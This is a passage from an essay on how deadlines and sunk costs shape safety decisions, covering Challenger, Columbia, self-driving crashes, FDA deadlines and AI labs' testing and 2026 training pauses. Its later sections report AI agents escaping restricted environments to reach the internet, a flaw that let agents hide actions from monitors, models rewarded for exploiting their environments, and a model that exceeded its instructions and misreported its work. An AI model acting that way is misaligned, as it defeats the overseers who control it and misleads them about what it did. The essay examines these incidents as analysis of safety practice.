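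| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring | Left the damage out of the next flight's readiness review |
| 1982 | The second ring might not work as a backup | Reclassified the joint, then waived the rule requiring a backup |
| February 1984 | Two joints had damaged rings after one flight | Accepted that some erosion might occur on later flights |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed the first ring on the coldest flight so far | Called the condition acceptable, and left temperature out of the summary for top managers |
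| April 1985 | A ring had lost 0.171 inches, and its backup was damaged too | Restricted further launches, then waived the restriction six times in a row |

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) describes how engineers first treated each new kind of damage as an increased risk. They then looked for a cause, made a repair and ran tests, which convinced them the joint would still hold. Their group officially classified the risk as acceptable, and the next shuttle usually came back without damage. When damage reappeared, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted, so the limit could rise a little each time without anyone deciding to abandon the original standard.

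In 1984 engineers calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095 inches. Managers approved the next flight on the basis of that 0.005-inch margin. The following year, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum.

A safety test of the booster seals before launch probably made the damage worse. Technicians forced air into the joints, which could blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas through. In the first nine flights, inspectors found damage in only one of the main booster joints. After NASA raised the air pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, inspectors found damage in these joints on more than half of the missions.

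The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, because managers took each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. If each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen 38% of the time (0.96²⁴). Such a record is weak evidence that the risk is 0.1% rather than 4%, and the damaged rings were a reason to suspect the higher figure.

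Vaughan gives several reasons why nobody broke the pattern. Many flights had no booster damage, and each incident seemed to have its own cause. Cost and schedule pressure discouraged the engineers from halting flights for long tests. Senior managers and safety reviewers had to oversee a vehicle with 60 million parts and depended on what the booster team told them.

In March 1983, less than a week before a launch, NASA waived its rule requiring a backup seal. This is the clearest sign of schedule pressure on a particular decision. Two officials told the commission that NASA granted the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but the official who signed it denied that the waiver was connected to the launch.

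### How the burden of proof moved

The evening before Challenger's launch, NASA and Thiokol discussed the cold by telephone. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the O-rings on the coldest earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

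Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Boisjoly testified that a senior executive asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to put on his "management hat". The managers reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers. Lund later told the Rogers Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready."

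Usually a contractor had to prove that its rocket was ready. That evening the engineers felt they had to prove it would fail, which they could not do because earlier O-rings had survived despite damage. If the evidence suggested a 20% chance of disaster, nobody could prove that the launch was safe or that it was unsafe. The shuttle would then stay on the ground under the usual rule but fly under the reversed one, even though the estimated risk was the same.

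Better use of the data might have helped the engineers. The managers compared only flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place across a wide range of temperatures. Including the undamaged flights shows that damage was more common at lower temperatures. It occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If damage had occurred on seven of the 24 flights at random, the chance that those seven would include the four coldest was about 1 in 300. According to Vaughan, investigators compared damaged and undamaged flights only after the accident, with data the engineers already had.

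NASA had postponed the launch the day before because of crosswinds, so it did not put the schedule above every safety concern. Schedule pressure may therefore have mattered most where the evidence was ambiguous and no written limit settled the question. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call, and the launch director, Gene Thomas, and three other key officials never heard of the engineers' objections. Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the engineers' advice.

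The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan thinks production pressure was critical but rejects the idea that managers knowingly compromised safety to stay on schedule. After studying NASA's records, she concluded that the managers had followed the agency's rules and made a mistake. On her account, long before that evening, the pressure had affected what both managers and engineers considered reasonable. Such pressure is harder to detect because people can truthfully deny that they put the schedule first.

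Neither account separates the effect of deadlines from the effects of the faulty design and poor communication. There is even less evidence that sunk costs played a role. By 1985 NASA was buying parts to test new versions of the joint, so it was willing to replace a design it had already paid for. It kept flying the shuttle in the meantime because grounding it would have disrupted future flights.

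### Columbia and the date for Node 2

A second shuttle, Columbia, broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights too, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem.

Before the Columbia accident, NASA had a deadline of 19 February 2004 to launch Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station. Meeting it would have required ten flights in 16 months. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described "intense schedule pressure" and called the date an "artificial requirement". The board also wrote that the White House and Congress had put NASA "on probation" (quoted by the socialist news site WSWS, 2003). If NASA failed to keep to its schedule and budget, the government might stop building the station early. Managers dismissed suggestions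 that the date would be hard to meet.

Columbia was on a scientific mission and was not going to the station, but a serious investigation of the foam could have delayed later flights. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) reports that Harold Gehman, chairman of the Columbia accident board, said every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while every worker reported a lot of it. An investigator who had interviewed only managers would have concluded that there was none. Some of the pressure took the form of encouragement. NASA had distributed a screen saver that counted down to the launch of Node 2, and when asked about the schedule at a press conference, a board member said that building morale can turn into "another subtle form of pressure".

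The board's findings link pressure to a specific date more clearly than the Challenger evidence does. But the board also blamed politics, budgets and complacency, as Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003) reported. Foam had been falling off shuttles long before NASA set the date for Node 2, so the date cannot explain how managers first came to accept the foam loss. Vaughan also wrote most of the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). This is partly why the board's account resembles hers, and it means the account is not independent evidence for her theory.

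### Uber's crash in Tempe

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because the product is also an AI system under development. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in November 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change made it harder to predict her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking, and relied on the human operator to act.

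The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. Uber had put two people in each car until the previous autumn, when it reduced this to one. It also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, to prevent the two systems from interfering. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

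The safety board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor risk assessment and operator supervision. Uber's self-driving unit had no dedicated safety division, and managers rarely reviewed the recordings from cameras inside the cars. Arizona's weak oversight was another contributing factor.

The board did not name a deadline as a cause, but journalists reported evidence of one. Days after the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber was preparing a demonstration ride for its new chief executive and wanted to start a driverless service by the end of the year. Its cars were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions. Business Insider later reported that employees felt pressure to make the ride smooth, which would have given them a reason to suppress sudden braking. If these reports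 are right, the schedule may have influenced the software's design. But the reports rely largely on unnamed employees, and a company with no deadline might also have tried to reduce false alarms.

Uber suspended its tests and resumed them on a small scale that December with two people in each car. Two years later, it transferred its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

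### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's dealings with regulators made matters worse. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff tried to play the full video at several meetings, but internet problems interrupted it, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive them, but it was working for Cruise and so was not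 independent. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the company then halted its driverless service nationwide. Cruise had been expanding quickly after missing its original 2019 target for launching a commercial service, so its leaders had reason to fear a setback. But no official investigation showed that this fear caused the company's silence. The case is better evidence of how a company can lose permission to operate by being slow to admit a problem than of how deadlines affect engineering.

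General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money still needed, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. These reasons all concern the future, and the decision shows that a company can abandon a very large investment. It doesn't show whether General Motors should have stopped earlier, or would have stopped without the crash.

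Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, persisted longer. It opened a fully driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. In February 2026 the company said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and had raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Even so, its early plans were far too optimistic. In 2018 Waymo had said that a planned fleet of up to 20,000 Jaguars could provide about a million trips a day, roughly 17 times its rate in early 2026.

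Waymo's later growth shows that a project can be many years late without being hopeless. In 2019, after ten years of spending and almost no revenue, Waymo might have looked like a case of escalation of commitment. Its growth since then doesn't prove that continuing was the right decision at the time, and it still has to earn back what its owners spent. Its parent company, Alphabet, had a large advertising income, so Waymo could keep human drivers in its cars without running out of money.

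Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and estimated that the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury. Waymo has a stake in that result, though outsiders can check much of the crash data. The sample was too small to compare deaths, because at the American average of about 1.3 per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death over that distance.

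### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The best attempt to isolate the effect of deadlines comes from medicine. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to review most applications by a fixed deadline. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals clustered in the two months before these deadlines, and compared the later safety records of these drugs with those of drugs approved at other times.

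Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving the FDA's most serious warning after approval. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The withdrawal estimate was very uncertain because withdrawals are rare. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, which in the same example would mean a withdrawal rate between 2.6% and 36%.

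FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the association was not statistically significant after they corrected them. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and a different group of colleagues, used more detailed data and again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before deadlines. This supports the original finding, but it is not an independent replication because Carpenter led both studies.

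Comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with those approved soon after suggests that the deadline itself contributed to the safety problems, though reviewers did not assign approval dates at random. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and also be more dangerous, which would explain some of the pattern. But drugs approved soon after a deadline were at least as slow to review, so they should have similar problems if difficulty were the whole explanation.

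Sunk costs are an unlikely explanation, because the drug companies had paid for the research and the reviewers had little reason to protect that investment. The reviewers could also meet a deadline by declining to approve a drug or asking for more information. If the finding is right, a deadline can worsen safety decisions even when the people making them don't profit from approval and are allowed to say no.

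### What carries over to AI companies

AI companies can come to accept faults as NASA did. A developer may release a model with a small known problem, see no serious harm and use that to justify a larger problem in the next model. Frequent releases increase the risk, because a company may approve a new model before it has studied how people used the last one. NASA made the same mistake when it reviewed Challenger for launch while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. The burden of proof can also shift to testers, who must then show that a model is dangerous before executives will postpone it.

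Lessons from physical tests apply less well to AI. Shuttle engineers could measure how much of an O-ring had burned away and how much it could lose before it leaked. An AI company can repeat a test thousands of times at little cost, but it has no comparable way to measure how close a model came to causing a disaster. On the other hand, a company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it after release, which NASA could not do with a shuttle after launch. The company loses that protection if outsiders have copied the model's weights.

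Outside regulators also had clearer powers in some of these cases than they have over AI. California could suspend Cruise's permits, and a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States without FDA approval. American officials have held up some AI models, but there is no equally established procedure for approving them. An AI company therefore often sets its own deadline and decides whether the model is safe enough to release by then. In principle, the company can move that date more easily than one set by law.

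The lack of clear accident counts is the largest obstacle to studying AI companies in this way. Waymo can report crashes per mile, and researchers can count drugs withdrawn for safety reasons. Harm from a general-purpose model may involve fraud, faulty code or bad advice, and its victims may not know that a model contributed. Researchers could find out which models were released just before a deadline, but they would struggle to tell which of those later proved unsafe.

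## How schedules and delays have affected safety decisions at AI labs

No inquiry like the one into the Challenger disaster has examined safety decisions at AI companies, so outsiders rely on company documents and on employees, only some of whom give their names. Company documents are good evidence of what a company did and when, because many employees would notice a false date, but weaker evidence of why. Unnamed employees sometimes explain why, though readers cannot check how close they were to the decision. Named officials are easier to hold to account but usually speak for the company.

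### Shortened testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post, citing unnamed employees, reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance and that safety staff had squeezed their tests for catastrophic risks into one week. One employee complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the testing team said that the team had completed the tests but that this was not the best way to do them. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

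That August, OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card, which describes the model's safety tests. According to the card, outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June. The single week therefore covered only part of the testing. But the card came out nearly three months after GPT-4o, so customers could not read about the tests when they started using the model.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its most powerful models, when it used to give them several months. The newspaper cited eight unnamed people familiar with the testing. One of them, who had six months to test GPT-4, said testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems,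 said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

By a rough calculation, testers with one week would have to search about 26 times as fast as testers with 180 days to have the same chance of finding a dangerous ability. Suppose testers need an average of 60 days to find the ability, and their chance of finding it is the same every day. They will find it within t days with probability 1 − e^(−t/60), which is 95% for 180 days and 11% for one week. Automated tests may be fast enough for abilities that the company already knows how to look for, but they are less likely to help with ones that nobody expected.

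Testing periods are also hard to compare because a model keeps changing while people test it. In its system card for o1, OpenAI wrote that outside testers had access to various versions between early August and mid-September 2024, about six weeks, which is much longer than the "days" in the newspaper report. But OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September, so testing continued until roughly the release date, and OpenAI did not say in the card how long testers had the finished version. A company's report of six weeks of testing can be accurate even if testers had only a few days with the final model.

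OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's preparations for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published it on 1 September, two days before it began releasing the model. In tests where people tried to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release, but it also wrote that it was still carrying out a new wave of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a model's safeguards. Either the company finished that work in two days or it began the release without all the results.

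Longer testing would not catch every problem. In its review of several incidents from 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect such severe misbehaviour. It has since added tests that target this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. An extra month of the old tests might also have missed the problem if none of them put the model in that situation.

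### Late safety documents

Other models' safety documents also came late, as GPT-4o's had. In late March 2025, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in a version it labelled experimental, and it published the model card, Google's version of a system card, in mid-April. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate card, saying it was not a frontier model.

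The dates are public, so there is little doubt that these documents were late or missing. The dates are much weaker evidence about the testing, because a company may finish its tests on time and write up the results slowly. But a late document removes one reason to delay a release. If a company must publish its findings before release, it is harder to put off dealing with an embarrassing result.

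### Changed commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards a model's capabilities require before work or release continues. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI explained that such a release could change the risks its safeguards were meant to address. It promised to confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment, and ensure that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

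The clause is reasonable if a rival's model already gives attackers everything OpenAI's model would. But if several developers adopt similar clauses, the least careful of them could lower the standard for all. In September 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra was its first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning it can find unknown security flaws and attack many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company announced stricter safeguards for Astra and did not invoke the clause.

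In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The change came in a new version of its safety framework. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

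Karnofsky (2024) defends such revisions in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* without appealing to money already spent. He compares early safety commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases to learn from its faults. He argues that proper research on AI risks could take decades, so companies should try imperfect rules and keep improving them. He suggests judging a company by how often it revises its framework and whether it eventually resolves the main open questions. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company, though the merits of his argument don't depend on these ties.

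Learning more about risk explains why companies change their commitments better than it explains why Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause. A company that learns more about risk should sometimes relax a rule and sometimes tighten it. Anthropic justified its change by saying that rivals might not pause, not that pauses had turned out to be unnecessary. It could have foreseen that rivals might not pause when it made the commitment.

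Anthropic later pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. In June 2026, the blog Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse, as it recalls in *Same Song, New Ticker*. Dario Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, WPXI reported. The blogger Zvi, cited earlier as thezvi, replies that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out or why he would then stop. The old commitment at least tied a pause to a model's capabilities, although Anthropic would still have judged whether a model had reached that threshold.

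### Delays accepted for safety in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. These incidents prompted some of the delays in the table.

| Decision | Length | Stated trigger | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | February to June | The model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws | General release | Limited access |
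| OpenAI's first training pause | Two weeks; until 28 August for one large run | An incident with its agents, and early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Some research, then smaller training runs under stricter controls |
| Anthropic pauses training environments | Several weeks; longer for some | Incidents during tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some cyber tests | Other work on models; existing products |
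| OpenAI's second training pause | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | Product launches and security tests |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | The model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | Public release, planned for October | Work on the underlying model |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January | A "higher standard of safety", with no specific incident | The first training run of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research; existing products |

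Most of these entries rest on company documents or on-the-record statements by officials. The length of the Mythos delay is less certain, because it comes from Amodei's October post on X. He said that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches, which calls the post defensive. Nobody outside the company can check how large that lead was. Anthropic had certainly withheld the model in April, when it publicly described the security flaws that Mythos had found, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts.

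OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the company's first pause. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and blocked its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers. It restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. Safety and alignment research moved to the new system first. OpenAI wrote that the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

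Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold. OpenAI had said in early August that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). By then the company was deciding when and under what restrictions to release the model, rather than whether to release it.

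This first pause probably ended too soon. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements. About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused again. During the second pause, it had AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. If OpenAI had paused longer in August and run the same tests then, it might have found those flaws before the second incident.

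Some flaws are hard to find even when a lab takes its time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

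Customers may hardly have noticed the second training pause. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), it began around 20 September, and OpenAI launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the following week. A pause in training delays future products, but models that are already trained can still go on sale as planned.

Anthropic's training pause was narrower than OpenAI's second one. The company stopped reinforcement learning in its higher-risk environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks) and stopped giving outsiders unreleased models for cyber tests. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still awaited manual review or better monitoring, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Axios' *Anthropic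 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its test systems.

A safety pause can also reduce safety testing, as it did when Anthropic stopped the cyber tests. The tests were themselves dangerous, so the company had good reason to stop them, but it learned less about its unreleased models during the pause. If it had kept to its release schedule, those models would have had less outside testing than usual.

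Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), these moves began in April, so they cannot all have been a response to the incidents that the company disclosed at the end of July. The company probably lost more product work to these moves than to the training pause, although the moves received less attention.

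### How much the companies gave up

The delays differ in how much the companies had already spent on the work they stopped. When OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run and Anthropic postponed pretraining, most of the spending on that work still lay ahead, and neither company had to write off a finished model. These cases are evidence of the companies' willingness to slow down, but they provide little evidence about whether past spending makes it harder to act on a bad safety finding.

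Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra are better tests of the effect of sunk costs, because the companies had already paid to train both. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for about four months. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, who now leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's decision is the clearest recent case of a company acting on bad test results at the end of a model project.

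OpenAI also had relatively little to lose from the decision, because it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and still had a new flagship model to sell. Although OpenAI cancelled the GPT-6.1 Astra release, it kept refining the underlying model for possible use in later versions, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports, so the work was not all wasted. Some news outlets called the decision a cancellation, while others, such as Associated Press (2026), called it a delay.

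OpenAI also did not face a clear choice between safety and sales. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, partly because it was less likely to stop and ask permission. Jain described this as a trade-off. But business customers also have reason to avoid an assistant that uses services without permission and then misdescribes what it did. The safety problem was partly a performance problem, so the decision is weaker evidence of how much revenue OpenAI would give up for the public's benefit.

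Anthropic's postponement of pretraining was the only one of these delays that the company explicitly said was not caused by a specific incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists other restrictions from the same essay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the software that detects misuse, and had limited its staff's use of one model pending more tests. It also said it would not use a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable during the model's first 14 days.

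The delay may be shorter than six weeks because smaller-scale research continued. Amodei wrote that this would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. If researchers recovered two weeks, for example, the next model would be four weeks late.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair point about competition, but the delay looks smaller given how fast Anthropic now works. In November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would advance about 77% further in a year than at the old speed (2 × 46 ÷ 52 = 1.77).

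Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's first pause. She argued, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that pacing AI development means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than waiting for a fixed period. By her reasoning, a two-week pause could be better than a six-month one if the company used it well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents. The second escape at OpenAI, less than three weeks after he spoke, supports his view.

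### Whether the companies blame haste

OpenAI missed several warnings before the incident that led to its first pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report. An internal team saw suspicious behaviour in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models during training for exploiting weaknesses in their environment. It conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

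In its August post, OpenAI added that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or use of tools. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed three of its incidents to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. None of these explanations involves a launch date.

Anthropic comes closest to blaming speed when it writes in its review that alignment and security must "mature faster than capabilities advance", but this refers to the pace of the whole field. The critical post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* likewise attributes the pause in training to what the company had found in its training environments, and does not mention a deadline.

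These explanations do not mention haste, but that is only weak evidence that haste played no role, as the denials by NASA's managers after the Columbia accident showed. Reviewers can confirm that staff let an evaluation continue and still not ask whether the staff would have stopped it in a less busy month. OpenAI's staff may have worried about delaying a model, or they may have thought the alert was harmless, as most security alerts probably are. To find out which, an investigator would have to ask the people on duty what problems they thought stopping the evaluation would cause and who would have objected.

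Several people in charge of safety or ethics at OpenAI, including Heidecke, left in the period before the first pause was announced. Axios lists the departures without giving reasons, so its list does not show that the company was overruling its safety staff.

### How sunk costs could influence a safety decision

An executive who feels that an expensive model has to start earning back its cost could shorten testing. Staff who have spent a year on a model may find an ambiguous test result less alarming than newcomers would, much as students who read about past spending were more optimistic about the radar-invisible plane. A company that has already trained a model it cannot release under its own rules might also change the rules.

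In a forward-looking decision, the hypothetical developer would ignore the money it has already spent. Suppose it has finished a model, and another week of testing would cost it $15 million in lost sales but have a 2% chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise cause $2 billion of harm. The extra week is worth 0.02 × $2 billion, or $40 million, so the developer should run the test whether training cost $80 million or $800 million.

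But suppose the developer would bear only $500 million of the harm and the public would bear the rest. The test is then worth only $10 million to the developer, so if it cares only about its own money, it will skip the test. This decision is bad for the public even though the developer ignored its past spending. A company can therefore shorten its tests for reasons unrelated to sunk costs, and an outsider who sees only the shortened test cannot tell whether sunk costs were the reason.

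To isolate the effect of sunk costs, a researcher would need two models with the same expected earnings, risks, competition and deadline, but different past costs. If developers tested the more expensive one less carefully, past spending would be the likely cause. No such pair exists among frontier models. A more expensive model is usually more capable, so its developer expects to earn more from it and to lose more from a delay. It may also be more dangerous, which is a reason to test it for longer.

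The public cases mostly point to deadlines and competition as the pressures on safety decisions. OpenAI released GPT-4o just before Google's conference, and employees complained that the date was fixed, not that the model had cost too much to hold back. OpenAI's 2025 clause is explicitly about rivals' actions, as was Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its commitment to pause. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to support a way of slowing AI development. According to Axios, the signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". People who want a coordinated slowdown have reason to stress competition, but many of them also see the pressure firsthand.

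In December 2025, after a new Gemini model outperformed OpenAI's in industry tests, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT in an internal memo and postponed work on advertising and on AI agents for health and shopping. He also told employees that a new reasoning model would come out the following week, according to Patria.cz's *Altman bije na poplach*, a Czech summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal had seen the memo, which makes this better evidence than an unnamed person's recollection. OpenAI responded to a competitor's success by putting existing projects aside rather than clinging to them.

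Sunk costs may still have played a part in Anthropic's decision to withdraw its commitment to pause. The company's minimum purchase commitments grew nearly fivefold in the first half of 2026, the same period in which it made that decision. Leaders who feel they must make those contracts pay off may be less willing to accept a long interruption. But the same confidence in demand that made the company unwilling to stop could also explain the growth in contracts.

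The withheld models are evidence that past spending does not strongly affect safety decisions. If past spending overrode safety findings, OpenAI would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and Anthropic would probably have released Mythos in February. A weaker effect could still exist without appearing in public announcements. Past spending might have delayed the decision to withhold a model by a few weeks, or led testers to excuse smaller problems that never reached an executive.

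No internal message made public so far shows anyone arguing against further tests on the grounds that the model has already cost so much. Without such evidence of sunk-cost reasoning, competition and fixed dates are enough to explain the known cases of shortened testing and weakened commitments.

### When a late model gives testers more time

Delaying a release because the model is not good enough to sell can make the release safer. While engineers improve the model, safety staff can study earlier versions and may find problems that customers would otherwise have discovered. This benefit depends on which version they can test. In the earlier example of three late teams, testing took the last two weeks of the schedule. If post-training overruns by six weeks and the company moves the release date, testers get six more weeks with unfinished versions but still only two with the final one. If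 post-training overruns by one week and the company keeps its date, testers lose one of their two weeks with the final model.

In 2025, OpenAI twice postponed its first open-weight model in years. In June, Altman delayed it by about a month because researchers had achieved something "unexpected and quite amazing". In July, a week before the new date, he delayed it indefinitely to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, according to Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek report based on TechCrunch. Altman pointed out that the company could not recall the weights once anyone had downloaded them.

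The first delay gave safety staff an extra month, but they evidently did not finish. They may have had to repeat tests after researchers changed the model, or they may have found a problem that needed more work. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks after the date it had missed.

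## Rules and roles that make it easier to stop

An executive who gets a bad test result just before a release has to judge it while colleagues, customers and investors are waiting for the model. A company can settle part of that decision before anyone has a result to defend, or give it to someone who wasn't involved in the project. Researchers have tested both approaches on students and managers and looked for their effects in company records. Some remedies reduce escalation, but none reliably removes it.

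### Targets and accountability

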